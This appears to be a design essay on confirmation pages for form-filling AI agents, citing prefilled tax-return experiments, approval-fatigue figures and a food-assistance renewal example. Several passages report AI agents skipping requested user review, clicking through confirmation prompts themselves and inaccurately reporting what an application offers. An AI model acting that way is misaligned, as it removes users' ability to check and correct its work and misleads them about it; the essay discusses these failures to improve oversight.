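A good confirmation asks the user about facts she knows, shows her how the agent arrived at its other answers, and leaves out details that don't need her attention. A list of answers above an "Approve" button isn't enough, because people often don't correct a wrong answer that is already filled in, even when it costs them money.

### Wrong figures on prefilled tax returns

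Some governments send people tax returns that already contain figures from employers and banks. The taxpayer has to correct any mistakes and is responsible for the result, as a user is when her agent fills in a form. Experiments with these returns are therefore some of the closest evidence on how well people check an agent's work.

In *Does using behavioural prompts in pre-populated tax forms affect compliance?*, Fonseca and Grimshaw (2015) had 559 UK taxpayers complete an online tax return for an imaginary person who had earned 52,300 units of an experimental currency from two sources of self-employment. Participants received real money based on what this person had left after tax and any fine.

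| Income already in the box | What participants did |
|---|---|
| None | 78% entered the right figure |
| 52,300 (right) | All but one kept it |
| 25,200 (one source missing) | Just over half corrected it, and about a third kept it |
| 77,500 (one source counted twice) | 40% kept it |

The 40% is a share of everyone who saw the figure of 77,500. The other results leave out people who overstated the tax they owed.

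A participant who kept 25,200 may have been cheating, because the lower figure reduced her tax. Participants who kept 77,500 lost £4.50 of their own pay, so they had probably either missed the mistake or hesitated to change it. Some participants left the income too high and entered false figures elsewhere on the return, which suggests that they were reluctant to change a box that someone else had filled in.

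Fochmann, Mueller and Overesch (2021), in *Less cheating?*, observed much more careful checking. Their 213 participants, mostly students, earned money by solving number puzzles in six rounds and then declared it on a tax return. When the return contained wrong figures, participants changed about 93% of those figures, whether they were too high or too low.

Several things made these errors easy to spot. The participants had just earned the money, had written down each amount, and had been told to check the return. The wrong figures were also off by about half the true amount on average. The two experiments differed in too many ways to show which of these mattered most, but a user probably has a better chance of catching an agent's mistake if she has the right answer in front of her.

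People who noticed a mistake didn't always answer truthfully. Participants declared 87.7% of their income on average when the return was prefilled correctly, but only 71.1% in boxes where the prefilled figure was too low, about the same as on an empty return (72.2%). The low figures led even participants who strongly disapproved of cheating on tax to declare less. A generally honest claimant may likewise leave an agent's mistake uncorrected if it benefits her.

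People also overlook fields left blank. Kotakorpi and Laamanen (2016), in *Prefilled income tax returns and tax compliance*, studied a change in Finland, where the tax authorities began sending some people partly prefilled returns in 1995. The rules for choosing these people differed between municipalities, so the researchers could compare them with similar people elsewhere who still had to fill in everything. People who received a prefilled return didn't have to respond if they had nothing to correct.

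Among people who received these returns, the number claiming deductions that weren't prefilled, such as commuting costs, fell by more than a quarter. The share reporting types of income that weren't prefilled fell by 1.3 percentage points, or about a seventh. When the authorities began prefilling the deduction for mortgage interest, more people claimed it.

The change had no measurable effect on people's total taxable income or the tax they paid. Some of the lost claims may also have been false, so we can't tell how many people gave up money they were due. But the result is a reason to be wary of review pages that list only what the agent entered. If the agent skipped the optional box for housing costs, a claimant who sees a page of correct answers may not notice that her rent is missing.

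### How often people approve without checking

Confirmation fatigue makes the problem worse when an agent asks for approval many times. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which in manual mode asks before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

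That figure alone doesn't show that people are careless. Most of the commands were probably safe, and if 97% of them were, a perfectly careful user would have approved 97%. Hyrax, a software blog, reports a more informative test, in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands.

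The numbers are second-hand and come from programmers reviewing commands, not claimants reviewing a form. Harder cases later in the sessions could also explain part of the decline. Even so, the testers missed more than four out of five dangerous commands at the start, before they'd had much time to get tired. Asking fewer questions would help, but a user also needs enough information to recognise a mistake.

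Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People may reject a plan just because they'd prefer a different approach, but the gap still suggests that they review one substantial proposal more seriously than a long series of small ones.

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. In auto mode, Claude decides which actions are allowed while other safeguards monitor them (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, but the company has a commercial interest in agents that can work longer without stopping.

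A similar system could block a form-filling agent from sending a form to the wrong website. But it couldn't check whether a claimant's cousin cooks his own meals, because that information isn't on the computer. Developers should therefore let software do the checks it can, and save the user's attention for facts that only she can supply.

### Questions at the field and review pages

An agent can raise a doubt when it reaches the field, or it can wait and show the user a review page. GOV.UK services use a "check answers" page, where the user can change answers before sending the form. This is sensible, particularly because some errors are visible only when two answers appear together. The tax experiments didn't compare forms with and without such a page.

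Fonseca and Grimshaw's results give some reason to doubt that a final page is enough. Before submitting, their participants saw a calculation of the tax due and could go back to change their answers. Many of those whose forms showed an inflated income submitted it anyway. The calculation followed correctly from the wrong income, so it wouldn't have looked odd to someone who hadn't checked the income.

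The same researchers tried three ways of making people check the figure that was too low:

- Participants had to tick a box before they could edit the income. Almost half kept the wrong figure, compared with about a third when there was no tick box.
- A warning always appeared beside the income. It had virtually no effect on how many people entered the right figure.
- The same warning appeared only if a participant tried to declare less than 40,000. The share entering the right income rose by 20 percentage points.

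The tick box probably did harm because it made correcting the figure more work than accepting it. A confirmation has the same flaw if the user can submit the form with one click but has to go back through six pages to correct it. Changing an answer should be at least as easy as approving it.

The success of the triggered warning is a good reason to ask at the field when something specific looks wrong. But the warning also mentioned that low figures were more likely to lead to an audit, so it may have frightened some people into honesty rather than helped them notice a mistake. The improvement was barely statistically significant, and the warning didn't work for everyone.

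General reminders have weaker support. The California Policy Lab's *2018 Tax Filing Season Honesty and Accuracy Nudge* (2020) tested a prompt about honesty and accuracy with people filing real state tax returns. It found a modest fall in mistakes about how much tax employers had withheld. Fewer than 1% of the returns contained that mistake, so the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

Making people confirm every line has mixed results. In an experiment in *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance*, some participants had to confirm that each amount they reported was accurate. This improved compliance only when the prefilled return overstated what they owed. People seem to have used the extra step to avoid paying too much, but not to correct errors in their favour.

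A benefits claimant might do the same. If the agent overstates her income, which would reduce her payment, she may object when asked to confirm it. She may be less likely to question an understated income, because it would increase her payment, although she'd have to repay the excess later. Line-by-line confirmation is therefore a risky way to catch mistakes that help the user at first.

The agent should probably ask about doubtful fields first and show the review page afterwards. It can group its questions if the next page of the form doesn't depend on the answers. The review page should then contain few surprises, so the claimant can concentrate on whether the agent understood her.

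### What to show beside each answer

Showing the source of an answer lets the user compare the two without searching for the document. The agent should already have a record of sources for its own checks, which it can reuse. The description of the source should be detailed enough to reveal mistakes. "From your pay slips" would hide the mistake of treating the claimant's $520 week as typical, whereas "from your highest pay slip, $520; the other three not used" would make it obvious.

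People may keep a wrong figure even when the form names its source. Fonseca and Grimshaw's tax form listed the income records that the tax authority held. When the form was prefilled with 25,200, participants could see that the authority had only one record, but about a third still kept the figure. Every version with a prefilled figure had this list, so the experiment doesn't show whether the list helped. It may have made the figure look official. The list also left out the other source of income, so participants had to remember it themselves.

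When the agent infers a value, the confirmation should show its reasoning as well as the source, so that the user can object to either. If the agent enters $1,935 as monthly income, it should show that it averaged four weekly pay slips to get $450 and multiplied that by 4.3. The claimant can then tell whether $450 is a normal week's pay, even if she doesn't know whether 4.3 is right. A label such as "estimated" wouldn't help her check this.

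The agent should mark only the answers it inferred. If every line has a warning, the user has no reason to look harder at one line than at another. This advice is based on design reasoning and the failure of Fonseca and Grimshaw's permanent warning, not on a direct test of marked answers.

The layout also has to work for people who can't see it. Screen readers read a page aloud or send it to a braille display, mostly one item at a time. If the sources are in a separate column, a blind user might hear twenty answers before reaching them. Each inferred answer should therefore be followed immediately by the word "inferred" and the explanation, and colour should never be the only sign that something needs checking.

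### When the user should type the answer

An agent could leave important fields empty for the user to fill in. This prevents a wrong figure from misleading the user, but it also makes mistakes more likely than if the agent had entered the right figure. In Fonseca and Grimshaw's experiment, 78% of people entered the right income in an empty box, compared with almost everyone when the right figure was already there and about half when the figure was too low.

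We can use these rates to estimate when prefilling produces more right answers. If the agent is right 56% of the time, about 56% + (44% × 0.5) = 78% of the final answers will be right, the same as with an empty box. Above 56%, prefilling does better. This estimate is rough, because some participants were cheating and real forms differ from the experiment, but it shows that leaving every box empty would be a mistake when the agent is reasonably accurate.

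Some errors do far more harm than others, so the number of right answers isn't all that matters. The published version of *Do behavioral nudges in pre-populated tax forms affect compliance?* concludes that prefilling is worthwhile only when the information is highly reliable. This suggests that a form-filling agent should copy routine details but have the user answer any doubtful question where an error could do serious harm.

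If the screen displays $1,935 and the claimant has to retype it, she can copy the number without thinking about it. The agent would learn more by asking for her usual weekly pay before showing its own figure. If her answer differs from the pay slips, the agent can ask about that specific difference.

Making people type an answer can also make "none" a deliberate choice. *Want honesty?* (2015), a University of Toronto article about research on self-reporting, mentions a proposal that tax software should make people type $0 instead of leaving a field blank. This was meant to increase honesty, though it went beyond what the researchers had tested. On a benefits form, typing $0 would at least distinguish a claimant who receives no rent from one who never saw the question.

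For an irreversible step, the form could require the user to type something that identifies what she is approving. In the *Williams* divorce case, a law firm's employee had opened the wrong client's file. If the last screen had required the client's surname, the employee would probably have typed the intended client's name, and the software could have stopped the application because it didn't match the open file. Nobody tested this, and it would become a meaningless habit if every form required it, but a few seconds of typing seems reasonable for an act as serious as ending a marriage.

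### Wording that doesn't steer the claimant

A question can lead the user to an answer before she has thought about it. *Default as advice?* (2021) describes an experiment in which 1,076 people made hypothetical choices about Dutch pension funds. About 45% to 50% chose a given option when nothing was preselected. Preselecting it raised that share by 19 to 28 percentage points. The increase was still 11 to 22 points when the preselection didn't imply advice.

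Those choices were about investments, on which people may not have had firm views. A claimant should be harder to sway about who cooks in her home. But words such as "usually" leave room for judgement, and she may assume that the agent has read the rules and picked the right answer. The agent shouldn't preselect an answer to a question of fact.

If the cousin has no income, adding him to the household would raise the claimant's monthly benefit from $162 to $408. If the agent asks, "You share food with your cousin, don't you? That would get you $408," it encourages her to say yes. If she says yes but they don't share food, she'll have to repay the difference. The agent may also record her reply as a source-backed value, although it supplied the answer.

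"You keep your food separate, right?" steers her the other way and might cause her to lose benefits she is entitled to. A better question is "Do you and your cousin usually buy food and cook together?", with "yes", "no", "it varies" and "I'm not sure" as equally prominent replies. If she chooses "it varies", the agent should ask how often they eat together instead of picking the closest category.

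The agent shouldn't volunteer which answer would pay more before the claimant has described her circumstances, but it needn't keep the rules secret. If she asks why it is asking, it should explain that the program uses shared meals to decide who belongs to a household. If she asks about the money, it should tell her how each answer would affect her payments, including any debt from a false answer.

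Fonseca and Grimshaw's successful warning wasn't neutral either, because participants read that most people in their position declared more than 40,000. Someone who had truly earned 38,000 might have felt pressure to declare more. An agent can do better by comparing the answer with the user's own documents and saying, "You entered $380 a week, but your last three pay slips were higher. Has your pay changed?" This points out a possible mistake without telling the user what to enter.

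### What agents do before they submit

Products differ in whether the user approves the answers or just the action. One Microsoft assistant for business software suggests values for empty fields based on the user's recent activity. It discards any suggestion the user doesn't explicitly accept, according to Microsoft's *FAQ about form filling assistance*. Microsoft's browser agent Fara-1.5, by contrast, can fill in and submit a complete form without asking again if the user has already given permission.

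| Product | What the user approves |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's form filling assistance | Each suggested value |
| Microsoft's Fara-1.5 | The submission, unless she has already permitted it |
| Claude Code with manual review | Each command or file change |
| Claude Code in auto mode | Few individual actions, because Claude decides which to allow |

Claude Code is a programming agent, so Anthropic's settings for it don't show how Claude handles forms in a browser. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model largely decides when to ask.

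Approving each value gives the user the most control, but a long form would need dozens of approvals. Approving only the submission is quicker, and it works if the user has read the answers. For a benefits claim, the user should instead be able to accept copied details as a group, answer questions about the doubtful ones, and then approve the submission.

In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked nothing in 22% of runs where the simulated user wanted to review the action first, so instructing the model to confirm is not a dependable safeguard. The browser software should hold back the submission until the user has approved the exact answers on the review page, and require new approval if the agent changes any of them.

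In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) asked users what they wanted from an agent. Eight blind people used one that ran on GPT-5 on their own computers for three weeks. They gave it 1,258 commands in programs such as Word and Excel, and it fully completed 52.5% of them.

In interviews, participants wanted the agent to explain what it planned to do, ask for missing information and confirm its assumptions. This mattered most for sensitive information and for steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting content or changing settings. One participant said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Participants also wanted help understanding a screen without handing over the whole task.

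Eight people are too few to represent blind users, and the study didn't cover websites. Some participants also avoided using the agent for banking, passwords or personal documents, so the success rate excludes many of the tasks where confirmation would matter most. But the agent's errors show why its own account of a form isn't enough. It once wrongly reported that Word had no option for custom margins, and a blind user can't easily check such a report against the screen. The software should therefore build the review page from the values actually in the form, not from the agent's summary.

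If a website adds extra confirmation steps of its own, the agent may click through them instead of the user. *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026), an independent researcher's account of a system called Affora, describes tests in which agents used web pages that differed in one design feature at a time. Adding confirmation increased the effort the agents needed. Splitting a form into several steps also increased effort, and was not shown to make the agents finish more often.

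Gao tested small and mid-sized models and didn't measure whether confirmation improved safety, so the result isn't an argument against asking people. But an "Are you sure?" box offers little protection if the agent that made the mistake also clicks "Yes". Website owners who want a person to check something need a way to make sure the question reaches that person.

One of Affora's principles is to prefer letting people reverse an action over making them confirm it, though the evidence for this is incomplete. This principle suits a saved draft, where the user can restore an earlier version, but suits a government form only if the office offers a real chance to withdraw it. In *Williams*, the divorce was already final when the firm noticed its mistake.

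### Measuring whether users check

Developers can easily misjudge a confirmation if they count only how often people accept it. Microsoft says it evaluates its form suggestions partly by how often users accept them. A high acceptance rate could mean that the suggestions are good or that nobody is reading them. The 40% of people who kept Fonseca and Grimshaw's inflated income, at their own expense, would count as successes by that measure.

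A better test would use practice forms with a few wrong answers planted in them. The developer could count how many of those answers people correct, how many right answers they change by mistake, and how long they take. The test should include errors that favour the user as well as errors that harm her, because people may be much better at catching the harmful ones. It should also include forms where the agent left out something important.

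The practice forms are essential because, as Fonseca and Grimshaw point out, a tax authority would face serious legal and moral problems if it deliberately put false figures in real returns. The same would be true of benefits claims. Developers can still learn from real use by recording which answers people change on the review page and which they later have to correct with the agency.

Participants should see some of the planted errors late in a long session. A confirmation that works on the first form may fail on the twentieth, as the test with dangerous commands suggests. This matters especially for caseworkers, lawyers and relatives who use an agent to fill in forms for many people.

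### A confirmation for the food-assistance renewal

Suppose the agent has filled in the claimant's renewal but wrongly treated her $520 week as typical, which gives a monthly income of $2,236. Its only information about her cousin is that he buys his own food. The table compares a poor confirmation with a better one.

| Part | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Your renewal is ready. Everything looks correct." | "I need a few facts from you before I can finish your renewal." |
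| Income | "Monthly income: $2,236" | "Your last four weekly pay slips were $380, $450, $450 and $520 before deductions. Was any of those weeks unusual? Do you expect your pay to change?" |
| Household | "Household size: 2" | "Do you and your cousin usually buy food and cook together? How old is he, and does he pay you anything to live there?" |
| Housing costs | Not mentioned | "What do you pay each month for rent and utilities? The form doesn't require this, but it can affect your benefit." |
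| Phone number | Not mentioned | "I left this blank because it's optional. You can add it if you want the agency to call you." |
| Buttons | A large "Submit" and a small "Cancel" | "Continue" and "Save and finish later" |

The poor version contains an error that would cost the claimant $72 a month, but nothing on the page would help her notice it. She'd have to remember her pay, know how the state converts it to a monthly figure, and do the sum herself. The statement "Everything looks correct" also discourages her from trying.

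The better version doesn't show her the wrong total at all. It gives her the four amounts, which she can compare with her memory of those weeks, and the mistake disappears when the agent uses her reply to work out the income. Suppose she replies that her hours often vary like that, that her cousin is 34 and cooks for himself, and that he pays her nothing. The review page could then include these lines:

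- **Monthly income: $1,935 (worked out).** I averaged your four pay slips, which gives $450 a week, and multiplied by 4.3, the figure your state uses.
- **Household size: 2 (from your answers).** This counts you and your child. I left out your cousin because you told me that he buys and cooks his own food.
- **Phone number: blank.** The form doesn't require one.

The page would also show her housing costs as she typed them, and group her name, address and other copied details under a heading she can open. Each line would have its own link to change it. At the bottom, "Send this form" and "Don't send it yet" would be equally easy to choose, next to a reminder that she is about to sign for all the answers, including those in the closed group.

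If she had replied that she was ill during the $380 week, the agent would have left that week out and entered $2,035. The review page would have to explain that choice, because the state may treat the week differently. If she were unsure whether her cousin's occasional dinners count as cooking together, the agent should look up the state's guidance or help her ask the agency before choosing a number.
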